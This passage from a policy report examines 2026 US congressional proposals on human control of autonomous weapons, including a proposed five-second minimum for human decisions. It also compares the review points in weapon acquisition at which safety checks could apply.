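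### What Congress proposed in 2026

Several members of Congress introduced bills on military AI in the weeks before the Senate committee finished its draft on 10 June. On 8 June Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Kelly promoted a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The committee's text mostly follows a third bill, by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but includes much of Kelly's. The Republican majority accepted it into the draft.

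The bill repeats the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and specifies what it requires. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. The weapon must also give them adequate information and record how it selected targets. The committee would write the senior review into law and make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that weapons work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The bill would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Its sponsors were not trying to halt autonomous weapons, since it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

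Putting the review into law could give it more force, because the Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive it. The Senate text does not directly address the directive's existing waiver for urgent military need, so it is unclear whether that waiver would survive.

The House Armed Services Committee took a looser approach in its draft, which contained a section on updating policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the department would have a year to update the policy and would have to include procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. These procedures would help to assign blame after an accident, but a commander identified this way would still lack effective control if the screen showed misleading information.

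The main argument against detailed legislation is that it could become outdated or obstruct an urgent deployment. Basumallik and colleagues suggest having a prescriptive law expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to revisit it. This would limit the damage from a bad rule, but it might also tempt programme managers to wait for a good one to lapse.

By early December, none of these provisions had become law. The House passed its version of the annual defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said the bill could pass if it were combined with another bill. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) described plans to combine it with a temporary spending measure before government funding ran out on 11 December.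 Negotiators had not released the final text, so it was not yet known which rules on autonomous weapons it would keep.

### Five seconds to decide

ARI has proposed a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive it, and defences that need to react faster would be exempt. ARI argues that a person with less time can end up approving attacks without judging them, and that the rule would make human involvement the default.

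A number is easier to enforce than a requirement for "appropriate" judgment, and designers could build to it from the start. For the anti-drone gun, five seconds for each of 20 drones would take 100 seconds, more than the 88 available. The air force would have to select the drones as a group, improve the radar or rely on the exemption.

The exemption addresses the wartime objection that a crew could die waiting for the minimum time to pass. But it would also cover many of the systems in which people have the least time, probably including Patriot. Where the rule did apply, five seconds might be plenty to confirm a ship in open water but far too little to tell a farmer from a soldier. A few more seconds also do little to help a crew that lacks information, like the one that fired at the Tornado. A minimum time would therefore work better alongside a test of how often crews catch mistakes.

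### The seven points compared

Under current American rules, a safety review can best combine useful evidence with cheap changes at the requirement stage for questions about people, and at the prototype stage for questions about the machine. Outsiders have little power at either stage. Formal power is greatest at production, when using it costs the most.

| Point | Evidence to review | Power to stop or alter | Cost of a change |
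|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of need | Past attacks, accidents and general research | Mostly with the service that wants the weapon | Very low |
| Requirement | Hazard analysis and trials on mock consoles | High within the service, low outside it | Low |
| Contract | Bidders' tests and demonstrations | High for the buyer until it signs | Low before signing, then rising |
| Prototype | First results from the weapon itself | With the programme, and no senior review yet | Moderate for software and displays, higher for the basic design |
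| Production decision | Realistic missions with ordinary crews | High, including senior review for some autonomous weapons | High |
| Software update | Service data and repeated tests | With the programme, and outside review only if the change is substantial | Low for code, high if it needs new sensors or more people |
| Service use | Real engagements, near misses and accidents | High for commanders, who can switch off a mode at once | Low in money, but possibly high in lost protection |
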